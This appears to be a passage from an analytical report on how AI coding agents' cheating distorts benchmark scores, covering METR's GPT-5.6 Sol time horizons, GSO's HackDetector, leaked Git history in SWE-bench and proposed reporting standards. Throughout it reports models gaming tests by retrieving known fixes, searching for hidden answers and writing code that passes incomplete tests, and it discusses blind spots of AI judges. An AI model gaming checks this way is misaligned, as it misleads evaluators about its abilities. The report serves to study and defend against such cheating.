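| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Other known problems with time horizons have much smaller effects. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting a fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

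METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because they depend heavily on which runs the reviewers flag and how METR scores those runs. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. That includes two of the three estimates and the upper part of the interval around the third. It adds that the prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different horizon even under the standard method.

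To judge the model's ability, METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That may well be right, but METR doesn't say how cheating was counted in those other scores. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

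Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* still uses METR's 11.3-hour figure to rank the model, placing it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR's usual rule applies to all three models, but it lowers the estimate most for the model that cheats most. Qwen fell from first to last in the NVIDIA study for the same reason. A model with an 11.3-hour horizon could be about as capable as Opus 4.6, or it could be more capable but have cheated on tasks it could have solved.

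### Why a few long tasks move the curve so far

METR's current task suite has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR has measured human times for only five of those 31. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so the point where its curve crosses 50% depends mainly on these long tasks.

The problem is older than GPT-5.6 Sol. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. A model that was weak at one type of task, or had been trained to avoid it, could therefore have a much shorter measured time horizon.

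An invented example shows how sensitive the curve can be. Suppose a model attempts ten two-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, and solves eight of the two-hour tasks. The table gives the curve that passes exactly through the two success rates.

| Long tasks solved | Slope β | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.60 | 10 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 0.33 | 38 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 0.18 | 420 hours |

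Changing three failures into successes raises the horizon from 10 hours to 420. The change brings the model's results on long tasks closer to its results on short ones, which flattens the curve. The point where the curve reaches 50%, 420 hours, is an extrapolation to 26 times the length of the longest task the model attempted.

Counting cheated runs as successes can lower the horizon. If the model solves six long tasks and its score on the short ones rises from eight to nine, the curve becomes steeper and the horizon falls from 38 hours to 26. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheated runs as successes raised the horizon by a large factor, which suggests that much of the cheating that affected the result was on long tasks.

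Part of the spread may come from METR's choice of curve. METR fits a separate slope for each model, though it has also tried a shared slope in a research note. Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. In the example above, if the slope were fixed at 0.60, the three extra successes would raise the horizon from 10 hours to 26 instead of 420. Extra successes could also no longer lower the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't report how a shared slope would change METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would probably bring them closer together.

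Longer tasks would help too, because the curve could then cross 50% within the range of the data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. With longer tasks, an evaluator would still have to choose how to score a run in which the model cheated.

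### Why discarding the runs is not neutral

Discarding the cheated runs neither rewards nor punishes the model for them, but METR found that it left no data for several informative long tasks. The reviewers must have classed every available attempt at those tasks as cheating.

Those attempts are informative because the model's chance of success on them, p, is neither very high nor very low. In a logistic fit, the information one run adds is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time, so another run on the easier task adds only about a fifth as much information about where the curve lies. Without the long tasks, METR had to extend the curve from the shorter ones, and the upper end of the interval became nearly 900 times the lower end.

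Discarding cheated runs can also bias the estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on its other runs of the same length. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs come from tasks it found easier, and 71 hours is too high. Gui's finding that models searched for answers mostly on the hardest tasks gives some reason to suspect this. The bias would be smaller if the model cheated out of habit, even on tasks it found easy. Either way, 71 hours falls between the other two estimates but is not a compromise between them.

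### GSO's HackDetector

The GSO benchmark began showing scores with and without detected hacks on its public leaderboard nearly eight months before METR published its three figures. To build the benchmark, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of ten codebases for changes that had made the software faster, and turned them into 102 tasks. The agent receives the slower code and a performance test. It passes if its code still works correctly and achieves at least 95% of the human expert's speed-up.

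Shetty and Jain (2025) introduced HackDetector, an AI judge, in November 2025. For each task, it gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's change, the model's change and a short list of criteria for telling real improvements from tricks. GPT-5 judges each change several times, and HackDetector takes the majority verdict and uses the size of the majority as a measure of confidence.

One task was to speed up a library that selects rows from a dataset. Reading consecutive rows is about 100 times faster than collecting scattered ones, so the expert's code checked whether all the requested rows were consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a faster check that looked only at the first, middle and last row numbers. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes that check, so the user gets row 3 instead of row 7. The tests missed the error because they didn't include such a request.

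A human programmer might make the same mistake without trying to game the tests, and Shetty and Jain concede that what counts as a reward hack can be surprisingly unclear. But counting this change as a failure is easier to justify than doing the same for a copied fix on SWE-bench, because a copied fix usually works and this code returns the wrong data. On GSO, counting hacks as failures partly corrects for gaps in the tests.

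The detector classified 30% of the average model's solutions as hacks. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of attempts were hacks that passed, and as many as 30% were for OpenAI's o3. Few of those hacks also produced the required speed-up. Hacks met the 95% threshold on only 1% to 5% of all tasks, so counting the detected hacks as failures lowers a model's score by about one to five points.

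The correction still changed the rankings, with o3 falling from second to sixth, Kimi-K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. Scores changed by at most about five points, so the models must have been close together.

The GSO leaderboard shows the ordinary score, called Opt@1, next to a "Hack-Adjusted" score that penalises detected hacks. The adjusted score is only as reliable as the detector. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had found, which helps to reduce false alarms but reveals little about the hacks it misses, since those would not be in the sample.

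Repeated votes don't solve this problem, because five verdicts from GPT-5 on the same material are not independent. If the model doesn't recognise a trick, it will probably miss it every time. By contrast, if five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. Using different models as judges, as NVIDIA did, offers some protection against shared mistakes. The GSO (2025) project has also released its evaluation logs and transcripts, so outsiders can look for missed hacks.

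HackDetector compares the submitted code with the expert's code, so it would have particular difficulty catching an agent that had copied the expert's change. The copied code would look excellent, and only the trajectory could show where it came from. METR's reviewers have a better chance of catching this because they examine the runs themselves, but this usually adds work to an evaluation that already takes a week or two.

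### Whether the two scores bound true ability

A model's true ability here means the score it would get on the same tasks if no shortcut were available. Counting hacks as failures may not give a lower limit on true ability, and counting them as successes may not give an upper limit.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks once each and passes eight, four honestly and four by hacking. Reviewers detect three of the hacks. Counting the detected hacks as successes gives 8 out of 10, or 80%. Counting them as failures gives 5 out of 10, or 50%, which still includes the undetected hack. Discarding those three runs leaves 5 passes in 7 runs, or 71%.

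The model's true ability depends on what would have happened without the shortcuts:

| What the model could do without shortcuts | True ability | Compared with 50% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 honest passes and 2 of the 3 detected hacks | 60% | Between them |
| Only the 4 honest passes | 40% | Below both |
| All 8 tasks it passed, and 1 it failed while trying to hack | 90% | Above both |

In the second row, an undetected hack makes the supposed lower limit too high. In the third, the model spent its effort on a shortcut that didn't work and failed a task it could have solved. So neither score is a strict limit.

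If such wasted effort is rare, the relation can be written as

T ≈ F + sD − nU,

where T is true ability and F is the hacks-as-failures score. D is the share of all tasks that the model passed with a detected hack, and s is the fraction of those it could have solved honestly. U is the share it passed with an undetected hack, and n is the fraction of those for which it needed the hack. F is a lower limit only if sD is at least as large as nU. In the first row of the table, sD is 20 points and nU is 10, which gives 50 + 20 − 10 = 60%. If the reviewers wrongly flag honest runs, those runs enter D as well and push s up.

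Where detected hacks are common, F will usually be too low. The sealed score fell between the other two in the *Arctic-SWE* audit, in Cursor's test of Opus 4.8 and in NVIDIA's tests of three models. It was about halfway up the range in *Arctic-SWE* and roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the way up in the others. The upper limit is less reliable than these cases suggest, since SWE-Master scored up to three points higher with Git commands blocked than with Git allowed, although that may have been chance.

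On GSO, the adjusted score F could easily be too high. Suppose the detector removes three points from a model's score, and the model could have solved half of those tasks without hacking. That alone would make F 1.5 points too low. But each task is worth about one point, so if the detector also missed two hacks on tasks the model couldn't otherwise solve, F would be about half a point too high. At such low hack rates, the difference between GSO's two scores doesn't show whether F is too high or too low.

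For GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours would be a lower limit if METR's reviewers missed few hacks and the model could have solved some of the cheated tasks legitimately. Both are plausible, but METR publishes no estimate of either. The SWE-bench audits are a poor guide to how far the true figure might exceed 11.3 hours. Models in those audits often copied fixes for bugs they could have solved, while some of METR's tasks take a human more than a day, and the model may have cheated on them because it could not pass otherwise. The figure of more than 270 hours is not a useful upper limit, because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the tasks METR used.

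## Comparing proprietary and open-weight models

Benchmark tables often list open-weight models, which anyone can download, beside proprietary ones, which are available only through a developer's or reseller's service. If a shortcut raised one model's score more than another's, the gap between their listed scores is wrong by the difference between the two increases. This error affects the SWE-Lego table, because SWE-Lego corrected its own models' scores but had only one published score for each proprietary model.

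### The proprietary scores in the SWE-Lego table

Tao and colleagues list six proprietary models. The last two columns below show how far each is ahead of SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B's single-attempt score with the leak open (A, 57.6%) and with the leak closed (B, 52.6%).

| Model | Harness | Score | Lead over A | Lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Internal pipeline" | 33.2% | −24.4 | −19.4 |
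| o3 | Mini-SWE-agent | 58.4% | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 66.6% | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Mini-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 71.8% | 14.2 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 16.6 | 21.6 |

SWE-Lego states that its hack-free results surpass "several larger proprietary models", even though Git hacking generally inflates those models' results. With one attempt, its model beats only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. With 16 attempts, it scores 58.8% and also beats o3, by two tasks, but two of six models is too few to call "several".

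SWE-Lego's win over o3 also depends on comparing the best-rated of its 16 attempts with o3's single attempt. Every model in the table that used test-time scaling gained between 2.8 and 16.8 points from it. If o3 had gained three tasks, or 0.6 points, it would have come out ahead. With one attempt each, o3 solves 29 more tasks than SWE-Lego does with the leak closed.

The paper doesn't measure the inflation for any proprietary model, and the likely amount varies from row to row. The first public report of the leak included a log of Claude 4 Sonnet copying a fix, so that model's score is probably somewhat inflated. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro came out after the leak was public, and their testers may have used repaired images. The description "internal pipeline" doesn't specify whether GPT-4o had a command line, which it would have needed to read the history.

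The paper measures the effect on one large open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which produced the trajectories that SWE-Lego learned from. On a sample of 100 training tasks, Qwen3-Coder-480B's success rate was 31% with the later history available and 30% without it. Tao and colleagues call the higher figure inflated, but a difference of one task could easily be chance.

### Correcting only one side

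Suppose a proprietary model has a leak-open score P and an open-weight model has a leak-open score O. Let x be the number of points that the leak added to P, and y the number it added to O. The proprietary model's lead with the leak closed is

(P − x) − (O − y) = (P − O) + y − x.

The leak adds x points to the proprietary model's score, P, and y points to the open-weight model's score, O. Comparing these two leak-open scores gives the right lead only if x and y are equal. If an author corrects only the open-weight score, the published lead is (P − O) + y, which is too large by x. Comparing a proprietary model's leak-open score with SWE-Lego's leak-closed score, B, is therefore right only if the leak didn't help the proprietary model.

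GPT-5 is the only proprietary model in the table that ran in OpenHands, as SWE-Lego did. It leads SWE-Lego by 14.2 points when SWE-Lego's score includes the leak (A) and by 19.2 when it doesn't (B). If the leak also added five points to GPT-5's score, the true lead is 14.2 points, and the lead over B is larger only because SWE-Lego's score was corrected and GPT-5's was not. o3 leads by 0.8 points over A and 5.8 over B, so SWE-Lego would score higher than o3 without the leak if the leak added more than 5.8 points to o3's score.

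*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* tested the open-weight Qwen3-Coder Next and the proprietary Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro before and after removing the later history, so the drop in each model's score is known.

| Which score is leak-closed | Qwen3-Coder Next | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.75% | 57.45% | Qwen by 0.30 |
| Qwen's only | 43.39% | 57.45% | Claude by 14.06 |
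| Claude's only | 57.75% | 50.58% | Qwen by 7.17 |
| Both | 43.39% | 50.58% | Claude by 7.19 |

The two models score about the same when the leak is open, but Claude leads when both scores are corrected. Correcting only the open-weight model's score makes that lead look about twice as large as it is, and correcting only Claude's score puts the open-weight model ahead.

Correcting both models' scores can favour the open-weight model. When Zheng and colleagues cleaned the repository history in SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points and the open-weight Kimi 2.6's fell by 5.0. This shifted the difference between them by three points in Kimi's favour, whereas correcting only Kimi's score would have shifted it by five points in Claude's favour.

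### Who can correct a score

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it on old and new images, in any harness, as often as they like. They can read everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and repeat the test years later with exactly the same model. SWE-Lego released the weights of its two Qwen-based models, so outsiders can rerun them to check their pairs of scores, but they can't do the same for Huawei's internal Pangu models.

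Testers can limit shortcuts even when a model is proprietary. The model runs on the developer's computers, but the harness can run on the tester's, so the tester decides what the repository contains and which websites the agent can reach. This let Cursor seal its test for models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar check by the evaluation company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers with search tools. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%.

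Outsiders have more trouble reproducing a developer's published score for proprietary models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to replicate OpenAI's results for GPT-5.3-Codex in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. It used three harnesses, including OpenAI's own command-line tool, and the best score was 54.0%, slightly below OpenAI's. A gap this small could come from the prompt, the settings, a change to the model or differences in access to the answers, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

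A correction measured by an outsider therefore applies only to the outsider's own test. For example, if Anthropic had already blocked the shortcuts, subtracting the drop Cursor measured for Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's much lower published score would give far too low a figure.

Some proprietary services also return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, which makes it harder to tell why an agent ran a command. In one log that Gui published, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trying to fix a timing bug in Linux. In its reasoning, it wrote that benchmark builders often copy a whole repository and reset it to an older commit, and that the fix might still be there. It then looked for the commit containing the fix. Without the reasoning, an observer would see some unusual Git commands and have to guess their purpose.

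Open weights lose much of their advantage if the tester uses a cloud service instead of downloading the model, since the score may come from a version that outsiders can't download. Gui left out the Qwen models because nobody has documented which cloud version corresponds to which open-weight release.

The benchmark has to be open too. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), which introduces workplace tasks for coding agents, notes that outsiders can't inspect CursorBench's tasks or rule out that they favour Cursor's own agent. The Tencent team published its tasks, tests, images and reference solutions so anyone can rerun and audit them. But once the solutions are public, an agent with web access might find them. The team has rewritten the requests so searching for their text doesn't lead to the original bug report, and it plans to replace the tasks periodically. Of the 80 programming tasks, 34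 still come from real commits that a model may have seen in training.

### What developers publish

Developers of both open-weight and proprietary models have published scores with and without exploitable shortcuts. Tao and colleagues did so for SWE-Lego, Song and colleagues for SWE-Master, and Cursor for its proprietary Composer 2.5.

Other developers, such as Xiaomi and Alibaba, give only the leak-closed score. Alibaba also cleaned the images for rival models, so the correction isn't one-sided and no model needs a second score. For a reader who only wants to know which model is better at fixing bugs, this approach is more useful than giving two scores for one model and one for each rival.

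Gui notes that OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing contamination. This prevents new inflated scores but doesn't correct the old ones. The SWE-Lego table still includes scores for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, which later authors may copy.

Developers need to name the images they used as well as the benchmark, because the benchmark's name alone doesn't show whether a score is leak-open or leak-closed. Adams and colleagues found that the published images of another benchmark, SWE-PolyBench, were clean, but the code for building them still left the later commits in place. One team could use the published images and another could build its own with the later commits included, and both would report a SWE-PolyBench score.

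### Eight open-weight models and one Claude

Gui's study from late 2026 seems at first to show that open-weight models are the ones that hack. Gui ran eight of them, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, three times each on 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks on which results varied a lot between attempts, since these are near the limit of what the models can do.

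The agents could read the code but not change it, and they had no access to the network or the later history, so they could try to find the answer but not succeed. Nearly every model tried. For Claude, Gui recorded only one suspicious pattern, a search of the installed software packages during a task about a build failure. Inspecting those packages was part of the task, so Gui treats the search as ordinary work.

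The open-weight models differed greatly from one another. The table below covers nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, excluding the one about the build failure. It counts a task if Gui recorded an attempt in at least one of the three runs.

| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
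| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Kimi K2.7 Code, like Claude, never looked for the answer on these tasks, while the two MiniMax models did so almost every time. Nine tasks are too few for a precise ranking, and Gui doesn't rank the models. One of DeepSeek's five attempts and one of GLM-5.3's three are also debatable, because they consist only of listing installed libraries and source files, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons.

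The study includes only one proprietary model, so it can't show how proprietary models behave in general. Gui left out the GPT models because they don't support Anthropic's message format, which the harness uses.

### Why Claude Opus 4.8 copied in one test and not the other

Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the hacking problem reported in 2025. But months earlier, Jain had audited the same model, Opus 4.8, at Cursor and found that it retrieved the known fix in about two-thirds of its runs. Gui cites that audit but identifies the model only as "one frontier model".

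| | Cursor's audit | Gui's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 731 from SWE-bench Pro | 20 from a private collection |
| Runs by Opus 4.8 | 731 | 60 |
| Web | Open | Blocked |
| Later commits | Present | Removed |
| Agent's permissions | Could edit the code | Could only read |
| What counted | Retrieving the fix | Trying to reach it |
| Result | About 66% of runs | None, apart from the package search |

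Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. If Claude had a chance q of looking for the answer on each task, the chance of no attempts in 20 tasks would be (1 − q)²⁰, which is below 5% for any q above 14%. If Claude looked for answers at the rate found in Cursor's audit, at least one attempt would almost certainly have shown up.

The blocked network probably doesn't fully explain it either. Most of the copying in Cursor's audit came from the web, which Claude couldn't reach in Gui's test. But Gui also counted failed attempts to reach the web, and Claude made none. In the NVIDIA study, turning off the network hardly changed how often three open-weight models tried to take shortcuts. Claude might react differently to a blocked network, but unless its instructions mentioned the block, it would have to try the network to discover it.

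The definitions also differ, in ways that partly cancel out. Gui doesn't count listing the full commit history, which Cursor's auditor might have flagged. But Gui does count web requests that return nothing, while Cursor's auditor looked for fixes that the agent had retrieved. If Claude went to the web as often as it did in Cursor's audit, it would look at least as bad by Gui's definition.

The harness and the prompt are more plausible explanations. Gui's agents worked in a planning mode, where they could inspect the repository and propose a change but not make it. Agents in Cursor's test had to produce code that passed, which made it more useful to check their work against the real fix. A read-only mode may also make Claude more likely to stay within the repository. The open-weight models searched anyway in the same mode, so this explanation holds only if the mode affected Claude more than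 it affected them. That is possible, particularly in a harness built with Anthropic's own software kit.

In Cursor's own tests, the wording of the prompt affected how often Opus hacked. The effort setting may also matter. Cursor audited Opus at maximum effort, where its gap on SWE-bench Multilingual was more than twice as large as at "high" effort. Gui doesn't say which effort setting Claude used.

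Running Opus 4.8 on Gui's 20 tasks with edit permission and network access would help settle the matter, especially if the test changed one condition at a time. Until then, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than either study draws. Opus 4.8 can work on hard bugs without looking for the answer, but under other conditions it looks most of the time.

### Whether models learn the shortcut in training

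Jain describes hacking as something smarter models get better at. Gui considers it a shortcut that models learn by training on repositories that leak the answer. On Gui's view, a model's tendency to hack depends on how carefully its developer cleaned the training data, so two equally capable models could differ.

Xiaomi's MiMo models offer some support for this. *Better than DeepSeek* (Franzen, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it came out in September, two points ahead of xAI's proprietary Grok 4.6. Xiaomi also released training environments for the V2.6 series. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of them leaked information through the Git logs, and links to a post with the same figure in its title by Vals AI, a model evaluation company.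 Xiaomi had found this flaw in its own training images by January and said then that it had cleaned them.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash looked for answers in Gui's test, as the explanation predicts. But on the nine tasks above it did so less often than four other models, and outsiders know much less about the data those models learned from. The leak also shows only that the model could have learned this behavior in training. To show that the leak caused it, someone would have to train the same model on leaky and on cleaned environments and compare the results.

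The closest experiment so far is the training run in *Arctic-SWE*, in which a small model exploited shortcuts more as it trained on leaky repositories. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has also seen agents learn to exploit loopholes during training.

Models differ in how easily they learn reward hacking. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that this may be because the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry hacking from one coding problem to another. When EleutherAI trained models on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily than Qwen 3. However, Qwen3-32B did learn to look up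 future commits when Xiaomi trained it with reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, because Xiaomi's model could use the same trick on every repository that exposed future commits, while EleutherAI's problems contained many different exploits.

If training is the main cause, open-weight models could hack more on average for reasons unrelated to their weights being public. Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and CMLKevin and Sun write that these companies assign too few people to checking the training environments they buy from suppliers. CMLKevin and Sun base this on conversations with employees, and they plan to offer such checks themselves, so they stand to benefit if the problem looks serious.

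Outsiders are also more likely to find flaws in open developers' environments. Vals AI could examine Xiaomi's environments because Xiaomi had published them. Proprietary developers generally keep theirs private, so outsiders can't tell what share of them leak.

### Whether openness predicts the inflation

The best evidence comes from studies that tested both kinds of model under the same conditions. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, cleaning the history lowered the scores of the four open-weight Qwen models by 4.3 points on average, or by 1.0 if Qwen3-Coder Next is excluded. Of the 13 proprietary models, at least seven lost 1.12 points or less, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost seven points. Knowing that a model is open-weight would therefore help little in predicting its loss.

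Differences between one developer's models can be just as large, as Cursor's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 show. The pattern may since have reversed. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A correction measured on one version of a model may be badly wrong for the next.

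Score inflation depends on the model and the test conditions, and openness mainly determines who can measure it. SWE-Lego's statement that its rivals' scores are "generally inflated" is therefore a poor basis for comparison. Deducting five points from every proprietary score, the amount by which SWE-Lego's own 32B model fell, would probably be less accurate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than making no correction, because that model lost only 0.05 points when its testers cleaned the history of SWE-bench Pro.

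## Proposed standards for reporting

No fixed correction works for all models, so every new score needs its own evidence about shortcuts. Since 2025, researchers, companies and government bodies have proposed ways to provide that evidence. The work would be split between teams that report scores and teams that maintain benchmarks. The proposals below are voluntary, and even the people who made them don't always follow them fully.

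### Stating exposure to the leak

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* tested models on leaky and cleaned images of SWE-bench Pro. It recommends that anyone comparing models on that benchmark either use scores from cleaned images or report the models' exposure to the leaked history.

Reporting exposure can take less work than a second set of runs, but exposure is easy to understate. The study counts a task as exposed if a passing run opened the exact fixing commit with `git show`. It calls this count a lower bound because agents can read the same code in other ways. GPT-5.3 Codex had no exposure by this measure, yet it scored 1.12 points higher on the leaky images. That difference may be noise, but a team could honestly report zero exposure for a model that had found the fix another way.

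The study only partly follows this rule. It gives the cleaned scores in an appendix, but its main comparison uses the leaky images. In that comparison, the study's harness matches or beats developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases. On SWE-bench Pro, five models in the main table beat their published scores, meaning that the published score lies below the study's 95% interval. The last column below repeats the comparison with the cleaned scores, assuming intervals of the same width (about 1.6 points either side).

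| Model | Published | Leak-open | Leak-closed | Leak-closed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 57.45% | 50.58% | Falls short |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.0% | 54.58% | 53.70% | Still beats it, barely |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.90% | 56.58% | Matches |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56.8% | 58.57% | 57.45% | Matches |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 44.3% | 57.75% | 43.39% | Matches |

In the leak-closed comparison, four of the five improvements disappear. The total of 61 would fall by only one, since matching a published score also counts as a success, but little evidence would remain that the harness improves scores on this benchmark. Some of the published scores may be leak-open, which would make this comparison unfair to the harness, so the rule works only if both sides follow it.

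### Publishing trajectories

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, encourages evaluators to share their trajectories. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, which it published in December 2025, notes that the SWE-bench project hosts the trajectories of leaderboard entries, which let outsiders assess how the Git leak had affected old results. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' trajectories that they were running it without. It had found no clear statement of the preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation.

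The main objection to publishing trajectories is that a trajectory from a solved task contains a working answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that publicly posted solutions can end up in training data. It recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive text that developers can use to filter test material out of their training data. CAISI's answer is to publish trajectories for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. Evaluators who can't do that can still publish their settings and explain how they checked for cheating.

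Publishing logs risks little for SWE-bench, whose fixes are already on GitHub, but much more for a private benchmark, where one published log could spoil a task. Dan and colleagues, who revised SWE-bench Pro, released all 5,778 trajectories from their comparison of harnesses. Their tasks also come from public projects, so the release probably revealed little.

### Reporting a separate cheating rate

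An evaluator can also report, as a separate result, how often models cheat. CAISI did this for its past evaluations, and NIST reports that people checked each case of successful cheating counted in the figures.

Reporting the cheating rate separately avoids the main problem with scores that count hacks as failures, which is that they mix a model's conduct with its skill. A reader who sees a high cheating rate beside a high score on a test with the shortcuts blocked learns that the model is capable but needs monitoring.

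Readers can't use the rate to correct a benchmark score, though, because the correction depends on how many of the hacked tasks the model could have solved without hacking. A rate measured on one benchmark also may not hold on another.

Any such rate also depends on the judge. NIST says that CAISI's cheating figures show what its tool detected and shouldn't be read as absolute claims about any model, since the tool may have missed cases. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI reviewers. To reduce their errors, it gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating, and combined the verdicts of several models. It also began with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged too much, then had people remove the false alarms. This should catch more cheating than starting with reviewers that flag less, but it will miss any trick that none of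 the reviewers recognises.

CAISI also wants evaluators to enforce the rules they put in their prompts. It suggests discarding the affected runs if violations are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. An evaluator who chose separately for each model would discard the affected runs for a model with few violations but count them as failures for a model with many, so the two scores would follow different rules. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this choice can affect the results.

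### Checklists for benchmark designers

Other proposals aim to remove shortcuts before anyone runs a model. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity (whether an agent needs the intended skill to solve the task), outcome validity (whether the grade shows that the agent succeeded) and what the benchmark's developers should report. The checklist draws on its authors' experience and on good practices and faults in existing benchmarks.

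At least one team has applied the checklist to its own work, *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science. A pilot on unmodified code repositories exposed shortcuts, which the team then closed. In the final version, a separate agent calculates the scores on data that the tested agent can't reach, and an AI auditor checks every trajectory for gaming. The team also reports how much results vary between runs and admits that it has no human researchers' results for comparison. The self-assessment is useful, but the checklist doesn't include outside verification of the answers.

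Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, propose the Agent-Eval Checklist, which focuses on security and has 30 yes-or-no items in seven groups. Under the checklist, benchmark designers should run the grader outside the agent's environment, keep reference answers out of the agent's file system and limit internet access to the sites a task needs. They should also run an agent that submits nothing and confirm that it scores zero.

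None of the checklist's 30 items mentions Git history. The item on answers in the agent's file system plainly covers later commits, but a designer who had overlooked them could tick it in good faith. The SWE-bench team believed it had already removed them. The checklist also includes little about reporting, apart from a rule against silently leaving failed or crashed tasks out of the total.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that working through the list by hand takes time for every new benchmark and every revision. They therefore built BenchJack, an AI agent that inspects a benchmark and tries to get full marks without solving any tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They prefer this to reading trajectories afterwards, which they consider costly and unreliable. But BenchJack is built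 to cheat, and ordinary models may never try the same tricks, so someone still has to read the trajectories to find out how often they do.

After one round of patches, BenchJack's success rate fell by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified remained easy to exploit because its grader runs in the same environment as the agent's code and trusts the results produced there. Wang and colleagues regard this as a design choice that patches can't fix. On the four better-designed benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, up to three rounds of patching brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%. Both the attacker and the agent writing the patches ran on Claude Code, so a different attacker might find more exploits.

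### Government guidance

CAISI suggests that each benchmark's documentation specify what agents may use and which rules belong in the prompt. This would take maintainers very little work and would have prevented CAISI's own mistake with internet access on SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI also advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others. One of its security tests forbade agents to look up further information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the affected program's source code. This put models that followed the rule strictly at a disadvantage to those that interpreted it loosely. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow the source code and forbid published analyses and attack code.

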